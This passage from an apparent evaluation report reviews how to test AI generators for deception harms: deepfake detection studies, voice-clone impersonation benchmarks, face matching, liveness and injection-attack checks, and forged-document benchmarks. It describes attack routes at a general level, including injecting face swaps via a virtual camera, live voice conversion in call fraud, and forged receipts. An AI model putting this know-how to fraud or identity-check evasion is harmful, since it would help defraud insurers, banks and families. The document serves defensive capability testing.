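Other training has made people more suspicious of real faces as well as fake ones. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. They also cite a study in which written checklists without examples made no significant difference. Somoray, Miller and Holmes describe the results of such interventions as mixed in their review of the field, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*.

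A tester who uses trained viewers should report their hits and false alarms separately. The viewers should also see output from the generator under test, because the analysts learned the faults of Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion images, and a newer generator may not make the same mistakes. Response times are also worth recording, as *MIRROR* (2026) does in an experiment with 50 people ranging from lay users to detection specialists. If experts catch a fake only after zooming in for a minute, a busy claims handler will probably miss it.

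### Viewers who have no reason to suspect

Participants in all these experiments knew that some items might be fake. Ivory and colleagues argue that this warning makes people more analytical than they are in ordinary life, so detection rates outside the laboratory may be substantially lower. Even with the warning, their participants tended to answer "real". Their study had no unwarned group, so they couldn't measure the warning's effect.

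Suppose RA-Bench's reviewers, scrolling through a feed with no warning, would doubt only 2% of real clips instead of 22.8%. If their d′, which measures how well they distinguish generated clips from real ones, stayed at 1.0, they would miss about 85% of the generated clips instead of 40%, even with the same generator. Their d′ might also fall, because people who aren't looking for faults will miss some they could have seen.

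To test unwarned viewers, a researcher can give them an ordinary task, such as processing insurance claims. Half receive a claim with a generated receipt, and the other half receive the same claim with a genuine one. The genuine receipts are needed for comparison because some people will question those too. The researcher records who questions the receipt, asks about AI only at the end, and then explains the experiment. Each person can be tested only once, because asking whether a receipt is real warns them about the next one, so this design needs many more participants.

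Most tests also show each item in isolation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers saw none of the social context that affects credibility online, such as who posted a clip and what others said about it. A good fake could look suspicious, for example, if the account that posted it was created yesterday.

Study participants have little reason or opportunity to check what they are shown. Kim and Kim cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which financial incentives didn't improve detection of deepfakes. But those participants could only respond to the incentive by looking harder, whereas someone about to pay a claim can phone the shop. Searching online is a less dependable check, and Kamali and colleagues cite evidence that it can make misinformation seem more believable.

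Checking can also cause harm. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services were delayed. Its staff didn't need to be sure the picture was real to stop the trains. A "real or generated?" test would have marked anyone who answered "generated" as correct, even if they would still have stopped the trains.

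A deception rate also leaves out the harm done when people doubt real items. Reviewers dismissed more than a fifth of RA-Bench's real crisis footage as generated, and participants in Synthetic Realities did the same with about half of the real nature clips. During a flood, such doubt could lead people to ignore a genuine warning. Convincing fakes may increase this doubt. Ivory and colleagues cite a study in which listeners judged real voices to be less real when they heard them alongside good clones than alongside more artificial speech. A tester can measure the effect for images and video by showing the same real items to two groups, one of which also sees the generator's output, and comparing how often each group doubts the real items.

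## Testing impersonation of a particular person

A cloned voice can sound entirely human and still sound like the wrong person. An evaluator testing impersonation therefore has to check separately whether the output seems human, whether strangers take it for the intended person, whether people who know that person do, and whether an identity-checking system accepts it as a match.

The answer that matters most depends on the scenario. The father in the phone fraud knows the voice well, whereas a fraudster who opens a bank account in his daughter's name may only have to get past software. A fake recording of a city councillor can work if it convinces voters who have heard the councillor on the radio only once or twice.

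### Sounding human and sounding like someone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, put two of these questions to separate groups of listeners. They took clips of 220 people from an existing collection and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using two short samples per person.

One group of 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. The median participant answered "same" for every pair of genuine clips from one person, and for 83% of pairs of a genuine clip and a clone of that speaker's voice. For pairs of clips from two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%. The other group, of 300 people, heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61%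 of the clones and 67% of the real clips.

These results don't conflict, because a clone can keep a person's accent and pitch but pause or breathe in odd places. Multiplying 83% by the 39% of clones that passed as human wouldn't give the share that succeed at both, because the two judgements may be linked. To get the combined figure, a tester should ask the same listeners both questions about the same clips, and save every question about AI for a second round.

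A newer and larger experiment, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), tests only whether synthetic speech sounds human. Its 1,768 participants judged speech from 138 synthesis systems. They detected 61% to 66% of the fakes from the types of system that were hardest to detect, which include commercial ones, and 75% to 77% from the easiest. A system in the hardest group could still imitate a particular person poorly.

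### What VIPBench measured

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) studied likeness on a much larger scale, with 124,876 judgements by 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs of recordings. It covers 100 public figures who speak American English. In each trial, a listener heard a real recording of one celebrity and then a comparison recording, and said whether both came from the same speaker. The celebrities fall into 20 groups of five who share a gender, age bracket and broad accent. A "different speaker" always comes from the same group, so listeners couldn't succeed just by telling a man from a woman.

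Tang and Groh made the clones with Sonic 3, a commercial speech model from Cartesia. They made each clone from a genuine comparison recording, which they also used in a separate pair, and never from the reference. Clones and genuine recordings of a celebrity therefore start from the same material, and a clone can't do well by copying the reference's background sound.

| Comparison recording | Pairs | Judgements | Answered "same" |
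|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, another part of the same recording | 100 | 3,676 | 91% |
| Same person, a different recording | 400 | 15,988 | 69% |
| Clone of the same person | 400 | 4,024 | 59% |
| Different person, real recording | 400 | 15,675 | 26% |
| Clone of a different person | 400 | 4,027 | 27% |
| Blend of two people's cloned voices | 8,100 | 81,486 | 38% |

On its own, the 59% understates how good the clones were. Listeners answered "same" for only 69% of the genuine recordings of the same person, so the clones scored just 10 percentage points lower. But some of the clones' successes did not depend on the target's individual voice. Listeners accepted 27% of clones of somebody else in the group, so a clone that captured only gender, age and accent might have scored about 27%.

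A tester can correct for both problems by comparing two gaps:

(59 − 27) / (69 − 26) = 32 / 43 ≈ 0.74

The numerator is how much more often listeners accept a clone of the right person than a clone of the wrong one, and the denominator is the same gap for genuine recordings. A score of 1 would mean that listeners can tell the target from similar speakers as well in clones as in genuine recordings, and a score of 0 would mean that they find a clone of the target no more convincing than a clone of somebody else. Sonic 3 thus preserved about three-quarters of the difference that listeners hear between these celebrities. Dividing the two values of d′ gives almost the same result, 0.73.

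Some clones were much better than others. A majority of listeners accepted 58% of the same-person clones and rejected 26%, and listeners split evenly on the rest. An attacker would choose from the best clones. A tester who does the same should have new listeners judge the chosen clones before reporting a success rate, because each clone received only about ten judgements and the highest scores are partly due to luck.

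When two voices were blended, listeners answered "same" 24% of the time if the target's voice made up at most a tenth of the mix, 37% if it made up about half, and 50% if it made up more than nine-tenths. The rise is gradual, so there is no natural point at which a tester can declare that a voice has become the target's.

VIPBench is a limited guide to the danger of voice cloning. Almost all its clones come from one system. Tang and Groh tested a second, CosyVoice 2, on only ten speakers, too few to show whether their results carry over. The ten most active listeners supplied 30% of all judgements, so the effective number of listeners is well below 1,290. In 78% of judgements, the listener failed to pick the reference speaker's name from a list of four, and some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Listeners also heard a genuine recording seconds before the clone, whereas someone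 who answers the phone can only compare the voice with a memory.

### Why 83% and 59% can both be right

Much of the gap between the two studies also appears with genuine recordings. The median listener in Barrington and colleagues' study matched 100% of these, compared with an average of 69% in VIPBench. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered a list of prompts through a web page, so two clips of the same person were probably recorded with the same microphone in the same room. Tang and Groh took VIPBench's clips from separate interviews and podcasts, between which a speaker's mood, equipment and manner can change.

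Barrington and colleagues also report that the median listener answered "same" for 3.6% of pairs that combined a real voice with a clone of somebody else. Putting their figures into the same formula gives

(83.3 − 3.6) / (100 − 11.1) ≈ 0.90

The comparison is rough, because these figures are medians and VIPBench reports averages, but it suggests that ElevenLabs' clones did somewhat better in their test than Sonic 3's did in VIPBench, by less than the difference in the raw figures. The type of speech may explain some of the remaining difference, because three-quarters of the pairs in the earlier study used scripted sentences, which listeners matched more readily. Clip length probably doesn't explain it, because the earlier study used shorter clips and listeners matched longer ones more often.

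Similar recording conditions have made voice identification look too easy before. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lawrence Kersta promoted "voiceprints" in 1962 by reporting that examiners matched speakers correctly 99.65% of the time from pictures of their speech. But the recordings were made at around the same time, the words were isolated, and the right speaker was always among the candidates. Engineers at Bell Laboratories had warned in a classified wartime report that a person's speech varies with the microphone, the situation and their emotions.

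### Speaker-similarity software

Recruiting listeners is slow, so a tester may prefer to score clones with speaker-recognition software. This turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

c = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

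Tang and Groh compared eleven speech models with their listeners. The similarity scores from the best model, resemblyzer, had a correlation of 0.656 with the share of "same" answers, so the model explained 43% of the variation between pairs (0.656²). No model could have explained all of it, because ten other listeners would have given somewhat different answers. To estimate how much of the variation was consistent across listeners, the researchers repeatedly split them into random halves and correlated the two halves' answers. After correcting for the smaller groups, they found that 70.5% was consistent, so resemblyzer explained 61% of what a model could explain (0.430 / 0.705).

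Resemblyzer's similarity scores are good enough for sorting hundreds of clones before a listening test. Resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, a higher rate than 72% of individual listeners achieved. The scores are a weaker basis for a final result, because listeners accepted high-scoring clones and blends less often than their answers to real recordings would predict. A developer who uses real speech to convert similarity scores into acceptance rates will therefore tend to overstate how convincing the best clones are.

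Software that is good at verifying speakers isn't necessarily good at predicting listeners' judgments. Engineers often measure verification accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the software accepts the wrong speaker as often as it rejects the right one. On real recordings, resemblyzer had an equal error rate of 12%, while four other models had rates below 2% but matched listeners' judgments no better than resemblyzer did.

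When Tang and Groh used clones as the comparison recordings and counted a clone of the right person as a match, those four models had equal error rates of only 3.0% to 4.6%. At the thresholds that gave those rates, the models accepted more than 95% of the clones as the person they imitated, although listeners answered "different" 41% of the time for the same clones. A clone could therefore pass a bank's voice check even if a clerk would have thought it was someone else.

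The exact pass rate at a bank may differ, because Tang and Groh's calculation uses a threshold that suits the clones. A bank would set its threshold using genuine customers' speech, and fewer clones would pass if they tend to score lower than real recordings. An evaluator should set the threshold on real speech, at a stated false-acceptance rate, before counting the clones that pass. That speech should come over the same kind of phone line the bank's customers use. Yang and colleagues warn that systems with excellent benchmark results can perform much worse when the recording conditions, speaking style or language change.

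### Listeners who know the person

Strangers match two voices by comparing how they sound, whereas friends and relatives draw on long-term memory. According to the research that Tang and Groh review, matching unfamiliar voices is considerably less accurate than recognising familiar ones. Familiarity could make relatives harder to fool, because they notice a vowel that the person would pronounce differently. It could also make them easier to fool, if they recognise the voice at once and stop listening for faults.

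Few experiments have tested whether knowing a speaker helps people tell their real voice from an artificial one, and the results differ. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, cite a 2021 survey of 200 people who told real voices from artificial ones about 80% of the time if they knew the speaker, and about 50% if they didn't. In their own experiment, 28 Spanish speakers judged clips from interviews with Spanish celebrities. They were 76.7% accurate for voices they knew and 73.9% accurate for the others, and the difference was not significant.

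With only ten real and ten cloned Spanish interview clips, that experiment is too small to rule out a useful advantage. Knowing a television presenter's voice is also very different from knowing a daughter's. The researchers made at least three clones of each voice and kept the one they agreed was best. In both experiments, listeners judged whether a voice was artificial, which is different from judging whether it belonged to the person.

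For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Then 47 of these participants and 47 strangers rated the voices for traits such as trustworthiness and competence. People who knew a voice rated the clone the same as or lower than the recording, while strangers tended to rate the clone higher. The researchers suggest that speech generators smooth a person's accent and style towards a common norm, which strangers like. If so, strangers in a test could rate a clone higher because of the same changes that a friend would notice. However, a friend who gives a clone a low trustworthiness rating might still stay on a call with it.

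In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of a social media creator and showed it to 65 people who followed that creator. Many recognised the voice but pointed out how it differed from the original. The voice did little to make them see the character's personality as similar to the creator's. A current hosted service might be more convincing over the phone, since the study used XTTSv2, a downloadable model, and the character's stiff face distracted viewers.

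Testers can use blended voices to measure how much error listeners will tolerate in a voice they know. In *VoiceMorph* (Shimizu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), 21 people heard their own voice change step by step into somebody else's. They stopped recognising themselves at a blend of about 35%. A tester could repeat this with the voices of listeners' friends and then check whether a generator's clones stay within the limit those listeners tolerate.

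A more direct test would recruit pairs of relatives and play each listener short messages over a phone line. Some would be genuine messages from the relative, some would use a clone of the relative's voice, and some would use clones of other people of similar age and accent. The tester would ask "Who is this?" to avoid suggesting an answer. Only a few people know each voice well, so the tester would need many pairs of relatives rather than many listeners for one voice.

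The results should include the raw acceptance rate as well as the corrected score, because the score measures how much of the voice the generator preserved, not how often this group of listeners accepted the clones. Suppose fathers recognise 98% of genuine messages from their daughters, accept 70% of the clones of her voice and mistake 2% of the other clones for her. The corrected score is (70 − 2) / (98 − 2), or 0.71, slightly below the 0.74 in VIPBench. But the clones fooled these fathers 70% of the time, compared with 59% for VIPBench's listeners.

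### Matching a face

Software and people can also differ in whether they recognize someone in an image. After reviewing a series of court cases, Bariach and colleagues defined a likeness as a depiction that sufficiently identifies someone and is likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it shows that person. This depends on viewers' collective judgment rather than any single physical feature. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that put his back tattoo on a model whose face was hidden, so a face-matching program would have had no face to compare.

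Where software makes the decision, as in many online identity checks, the tester needs a face-match score. The software turns each photo into an embedding and measures how similar the embeddings are, as with voices. Its operator sets the threshold for a match by choosing a false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly accepts. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, cites a mandatory maximum false match rate of 0.01% in requirements associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login. At that setting, the best face-recognition software wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of pairs of photos of the same person, a share called the false non-match rate.

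An impersonation test should keep the match threshold fixed and count how many fakes of a person match a genuine photo of them on file. For comparison, the tester should also report how many new genuine photos of the person pass. The photo on file must not be one that the generator received as a reference, because a generator could then score well by reproducing it, even if it couldn't show the person from another angle.

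Setting a match threshold with a false match rate of 0.01% requires a large collection of photos. The widely used Labeled Faces in the Wild test has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so at that rate the software should wrongly accept 0.3 of them on average. Even if the software made no false matches, a test would need about 30,000 independent pairs to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.01%.

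The photos used to set a match threshold also have to resemble the people under test. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for research on rare diseases, tested privacy by checking whether synthetic faces matched real faces in the training data. The face-recognition software distinguished between patients less accurately than between the adults on whom its developers had calibrated it, so the researchers set each threshold using real photos of their own patients. At a threshold that accepted 1% of comparisons between real images, only 0.17% of 4,746 synthetic faces matched a training face. Two other face-recognition models gave 0.13% and 0.15%.

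That low rate is good for privacy because the synthetic faces didn't reveal who the patients were. An impersonation test can use the same procedure, but a high pass rate is then the worrying result. Public results from such tests of Nano Banana Pro, ChatGPT Images 2.5 and their competitors are hard to find, so an evaluator will probably have to run the tests.

Testers should count morphs separately. A morph blends two people's faces so that both can use the same identity document, and NIST has long tested software designed to detect such pictures. A morph made by an image generator should count as a success only if both people match it at the fixed threshold. Averaging the two scores could hide a picture that looks like only one of them.

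### Liveness checks and their standards

*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a typical remote identity check. The customer photographs an identity document, the phone reads the document's chip if there is one, and software compares a selfie with the document's portrait. Many services add a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera.

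An attacker can hold a mask, printed photo or screen up to the camera (a presentation attack), or bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software (an injection attack). A laboratory director quoted in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* says that good liveness checks easily recognise a screen, which encourages attackers to switch to injection.

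Presentation attacks and injection attacks have separate standards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 (2023) covers the testing of defences against presentation attacks and excludes attacks made anywhere other than at the capture device. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers injection attacks and leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard. Passing only the ISO/IEC test is therefore no evidence that a product can stop an injected face swap.

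European rules for proving identity to trust services, such as providers of electronic signatures, now require independent testing under CEN's specification. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reported that the testing laboratory iBeta began offering these tests in June 2026 and that an international standard should follow in 2027. The developers of that standard, ISO/IEC 25456, are basing it on the European specification, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

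Testers report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it wrongly classifies as attacks.

These standards evaluate the identity check, but a dangerous-capability evaluation can use the same set-up to compare generators by keeping the identity check fixed. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), a later edition, excludes injected fakes that were rejected because of poor quality. An evaluation of the generator should instead count these as failed attacks.

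### A live test with face swaps

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested a liveness check against attackers who responded in real time. Users had to hold still for two seconds and then carry out a random series of actions, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. Six volunteers each completed six genuine sessions and 12 in which software replaced their face with another person's as they moved. Half of the attacks used DeepFaceLive, with a ready-made model of the target's face, and half used FaceFusion, with four photos of the target. The researchers fed the altered video into the check through a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam.

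The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). With so few attacks, the true attack success rate could be nearly 10%, and the small number of volunteers, six, adds to the uncertainty. The researchers also excluded sessions that timed out and did not record how many there were. The system requires users to finish every action in time, so including these sessions could have lowered the attackers' success rate and raised the share of genuine sessions rejected.

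The actions helped expose the fakes. Firc and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The detector they used had an AUC of 0.878 while users held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions. The table shows the AUC for single actions of each kind.

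| Requested action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combine two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

FaceFusion's output was harder to detect when part of the face was covered, even though covering the face should disrupt a face swap. The tool has an optional mask that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face. Firc and colleagues left the mask on for every FaceFusion session, so they couldn't show that it caused the drop in detection. The result could also be chance, since it was the only clear difference among eight comparisons. Still, an attacker can choose a tool's settings to suit the expected challenge, and testers should be allowed to do the same.

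Slower responses were another clue that a session was not genuine. The median time to complete an action was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. Part of the difference is processing delay, which faster hardware could reduce.

The experiment measured whether the system noticed the face swap, not whether the swapped face matched the target's identity document. An attacker has to pass both checks:

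P(verified) = P(face matches) × P(passes liveness, given a match)

There may be a trade-off between the two probabilities. A tool that changes the attacker's face more may produce a better match but leave more visible errors when the head turns. The tester should therefore run both checks on the same sessions.

DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion are specialised face-swap programs, so the results don't show what a general image or video generator adds. An image generator could still help an attacker prepare, for example by producing side views of the target when the attacker has only one frontal photo. A tester could measure this by comparing swaps made from four genuine photos with swaps made from one genuine photo and three generated ones.

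### Live phone and video calls

A fraudster on a phone call can produce the target's voice in two ways. Voice conversion changes the fraudster's speech into the target's voice but keeps the original timing and emphasis. Text-to-speech requires a person or a language model to write each reply first. *Expose Your Disguise* (2026) reports that live voice conversion now adds less than 100 milliseconds of delay. It also says this technique was used in the $25 million video-call fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup made 15 transfers.

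The paper describes text-to-speech as unsuitable for live fraud because its delivery is less natural. That judgement may be out of date for fast, expressive generators like Eleven v4. An evaluator should test both methods and measure the delay from the end of the listener's question to the start of the spoken answer, including the time needed to write the answer.

Tests with recordings give some idea of how a listener could detect a cloned voice during a call. In a follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found that median accuracy at telling real voices from clones was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. López-Jareño and colleagues' participants recognised 71% of cloned Spanish interviews but only 51% of cloned Spanish audiobooks. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. But their follow-up used only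 25 new clips and couldn't separate the effect of unscripted speech from that of longer clips. Voice conversion might also weaken this defence, since the hesitations in unscripted speech would come from a real person.

None of these voice experiments used a clone on a live call with someone who knew the target. A tester could do this by having the real person make some of the calls and an operator using the generator make the others, over the same line. The listener could interrupt and ask anything, and would say afterwards who they thought had called and when any doubts began. Testing whether the listener would also have sent money would require a different experiment.

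A call can fail because the operator doesn't know something, even if the voice is perfect. The listener might ask for the name of the family dog, for example. The tester should give every operator the same short briefing, limited to what the fraudster in the scenario could find out. The tester should also note whether the voice or an answer made each listener suspicious.

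## Testing fabricated documents and images as evidence

A claims handler looking at a receipt has to decide whether a sale took place from a shop's name, a date, a total and perhaps a crease in the paper, with no familiar voice or face for comparison. Researchers published several large tests of forged documents in 2026, but most of them score only the image and don't measure what a person decides after seeing it.

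### What gives an image weight as evidence

The text has to be legible and correct. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, measured this with software that reads text in pictures. They listed the details in each prompt that mattered most, such as sums of money, drug doses and names, and counted how many the software could find in the image:

hit rate = details found in the image / details in the prompt

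GPT Image 2 scored 70.0%, Seedream 5 Lite 62.8%, Nano Banana 2 57.4% and Qwen-Image-2 41.8%. A forger needs every important detail to be right. If a receipt had five such details, and each independently had a 70% chance of being right, only 17% of receipts would have all five right. The real share is probably higher, because the reading software also makes mistakes and details in the same picture tend to be right or wrong together.

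A fabricated document's layout has to match what the receiver is used to. A handler who has seen thousands of receipts may not know why one looks odd, but will notice a tax number in the wrong place. A familiar setting can also make a picture seem more authoritative. Wu and colleagues report that Google removed an image generator from Google Earth in 2026 after misleading pictures made with it had spread.

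Signs of how a document reached the viewer can also make a fabricated document more credible. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "credible circulation" and give examples such as scanner shadows, curved paper and glare on a photographed screen. These marks can make a generator's mistakes, such as a smudged logo, look like the result of a bad photo.

An insurance claim often includes several files, such as a receipt, a photo of a broken laptop and a bank statement. The price, date and serial number have to match across the files and fit facts that the insurer can look up, such as whether the shop was open that day. A tester can list every fact that appears in more than one file and count the contradictions. The benchmarks described below score images one at a time, so they don't detect contradictions between files.

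Finally, the receiver has to accept the image without checking its source, which no score given to the image alone can measure.

### What FVH-Bench measured

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators would make pictures that help someone cause harm, even if the pictures show nothing violent or obscene. AI agents running on GPT-5.4 drafted 750 requests. Five people reviewed each draft that passed an automatic check, and the researchers kept the 669 that at least four approved.

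Each request has one of five harmful functions: helping someone carry out a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, simulating an app or conversation, borrowing an institution's authority, or making a harmful message persuasive. Dangerous actions and borrowed authority are the largest groups, so the overall averages only partly reflect the results for fabricated evidence.

All 11 generators received the same requests. Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) then scored every image from 1 to 5 on three measures:

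- Prompt-following is the average of up to six scores, covering the type of document, its layout, content, text, freedom from stray elements and overall visual quality.
- Realisation measures how fully the image shows the harmful content that the prompt asked for.
- Usability measures how well the image, as it stands, would serve the harmful purpose. For fabricated evidence, this means how credible the false claim would look to an ordinary viewer without forensic tools.

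| Generator | Usability | Realisation | Prompt-following | Refused | Realisation above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 4.20 | 4.93 | 4.64 | 5.38% | 94.62% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 4.18 | 4.76 | 4.57 | 1.05% | 78.62% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 4.14 | 4.91 | 4.55 | 3.59% | 91.69% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 4.06 | 4.84 | 4.62 | 2.54% | 85.56% |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 3.91 | 4.67 | 4.39 | 2.84% | 70.55% |
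| Seedream 4.5 | 3.87 | 4.56 | 4.06 | 1.94% | 58.56% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.84 | 4.59 | 4.33 | 2.99% | 62.48% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 3.73 | 4.37 | 4.09 | 2.54% | 38.44% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 3.67 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 2.69% | 24.81% |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 3.53 | 3.83 | 3.79 | 0.90% | 21.97% |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 3.46 | 3.68 | 3.73 | 0.45% | 16.62% |

The generators refused only 2.45% of requests on average. A real forger might get more refusals, because the agent that wrote the requests was told to use placeholders for sensitive details. A request that names a real bank could trigger a filter that these requests did not.

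Realisation averaged 4.46 across the generators. This is slightly inconsistent with the paper's averages for the five functions, which are between 4.50 and 4.63, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

Average usability was 3.87 overall, ranging from 3.57 for fabricated evidence to 4.09 for persuasive messages. The low score for evidence may partly reflect the requests. Both forged records shown as examples in the paper contradict themselves. One is a laboratory certificate that declares water safe while listing measurements above the legal limits, whereas a forger would ask for lower measurements. The judges were also told that placeholders can limit usability. The 3.57 is an average over all 11 generators, but a forger can choose the best one.

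To check the AI judges, Zhu and colleagues had three people score each of 300 images. The rank correlations between human and AI scores were 0.89 to 0.94, and the scores differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average. The people used the same scoring guide as the AI judges and had read the request for each image, so they knew the documents were fake. Their agreement shows that AI judges can apply the guide much as people do, but not that a claims handler would accept a fake receipt.

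The researchers also compared 100 images with plain-text versions of the same requests. Five raters judged the images more useful for all five harmful functions, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and simulated apps. This comparison is the closest the study comes to a baseline, but it is a weak one for receipts, because a forger without an image generator would edit a photo or a template rather than send the insurer plain text.

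### What the "above 4" column counts

Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as the share of assessed images with a realisation score above 4. The three judges gave whole numbers, so an image needs at least 13 of 15 points to count, and a 4 from every judge is not enough. This is why Seedream 5.0 Lite can average 4.37 and still have only 38% of its images above 4.

The researchers seem to have used a different denominator for the percentages, the total number of requests. GPT Image 2 refused 36 of the 669 requests, which leaves 633, and 633 / 669 is 94.62%, exactly the figure in the column. This would mean that every image GPT Image 2 produced scored above 4. Five other generators' figures also match a whole number divided by 669, which only about one percentage in 15 would do by chance. The remaining five fit slightly smaller totals, as they would if the researchers had left out a few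 requests that failed for technical reasons.

Counting refusals as failures makes little difference here because refusals were rare. Excluding them would raise Nano Banana 2's figure from 62.5% to 64.4%. But if a generator refused half of all requests and fully realised the harm in every image it did make, the column would show 50%. A reader who took this as a measure of image quality would underestimate what the generator could produce for someone who got past its refusals. A report should give the refusal rate, the share of images that succeed and the share of all requests that succeed.

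### Does better prompt-following mean more harm?

Across the 11 generators, prompt-following has a rank correlation of 0.96 with realisation and 0.95 with usability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger generators tend to produce more harmful images, but don't claim that one causes the other.

Much of this correlation is built into the scoring. Every prompt asks for something harmful, so a generator that follows the prompt completely has also realised the harm completely. The same judges give all three scores, and the scoring guides overlap. For example, an unreadable table lowers the text score within prompt-following, limits realisation to 4 if the table contains a substantial part of the harmful content, and lowers usability if viewers can't make out the false claim.

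The researchers also compared individual images, adjusting for differences between generators and between prompts. Text quality correlated with realisation at 0.44, and layout correlated with usability at 0.43. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.96 across generators, because they use separate parts of the prompt-following score and averaging hundreds of images per generator removes a lot of noise. They do suggest that the link is weaker for individual forgeries than the ranking of generators implies.

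A better test would use different judges for each measurement. One group could score each generator on harmless documents, such as menus and timetables. A second group, who hadn't seen the prompts, could say whether they would accept the generator's forgeries as genuine. A high correlation between the two sets of scores would be evidence that skill at making harmless documents carries over to forgery.

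### Why generators and filters let forgeries through

A generator could refuse to make evidence for claims it can identify as false. *False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators on 1,000 false claims about public matters such as elections, disasters and health. The study requested each claim in ten formats, including a newspaper page, an official document and a chat record. It also asked the models whether the claims were true.

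| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Requests that produced a faithful image of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 58% | 89% |
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 77% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 46% | 73% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 56% |

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false but still illustrated most of them. Ye and colleagues propose making the model check the facts before it generates an image. That might stop a fake election notice but not the fake laptop receipt, because no public source records whether a particular policyholder bought a laptop.

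Filters that inspect the finished image have a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety filters on 500 harmful images from their benchmark, and the filters caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. Their own method, which checks each image against a list of conditions for every harmful function, caught 90.8% when running on GPT-5.4 and flagged none of 200 harmless images. But its conditions for fabricated evidence include visible signs of fabrication or deception, such as conflicting fields. A receipt with a plausible shop, correct sums and matching dates shows no such signs, so the method may work worst on the most useful forgeries.

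### Telling forged documents from real ones

Other benchmarks ask whether anyone can recognise a forged document as AI-generated.

| | FVH-Bench | SynCred-Bench | TextFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated items | One set of 669 requests, given to 11 generators | 600 images from GPT Image 2 | 10,000 images |
| Real items | None in the main test | 450 | 10,000 |
| Judges | Three AI models, checked against people | 20 students, 15 AI models and six detectors | 17 detection methods |
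| Question | Would this serve its harmful purpose? | Is this AI-generated? | Is this AI-generated? |

SynCred-Bench covers notices, invoices, chat windows, certificates, charts and exam papers, in Chinese and English. Yang and colleagues regenerated images whose claims were missing or unreadable and rejected any with obvious faults. The results therefore apply to selected fakes and don't show how many attempts a good one takes.

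The students judged 100 of the fakes and 100 real images, with five students assigned to each image. They recognised 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly called 35.8% of the real images generated, so

d′ = z(0.602) − z(0.358) = 0.26 + 0.36 ≈ 0.6

These students had more trouble telling forged documents from real ones than the reviewers in RA-Bench had with crisis footage, where d′ was about 1.0. Taking the majority answer of five students raised d′ to about 0.9, which suggests an office could catch more forgeries by having several people look at doubtful documents. The researchers had edited some of the real images by hand to get enough of the rarer styles, and these edits may have caused some of the false alarms.

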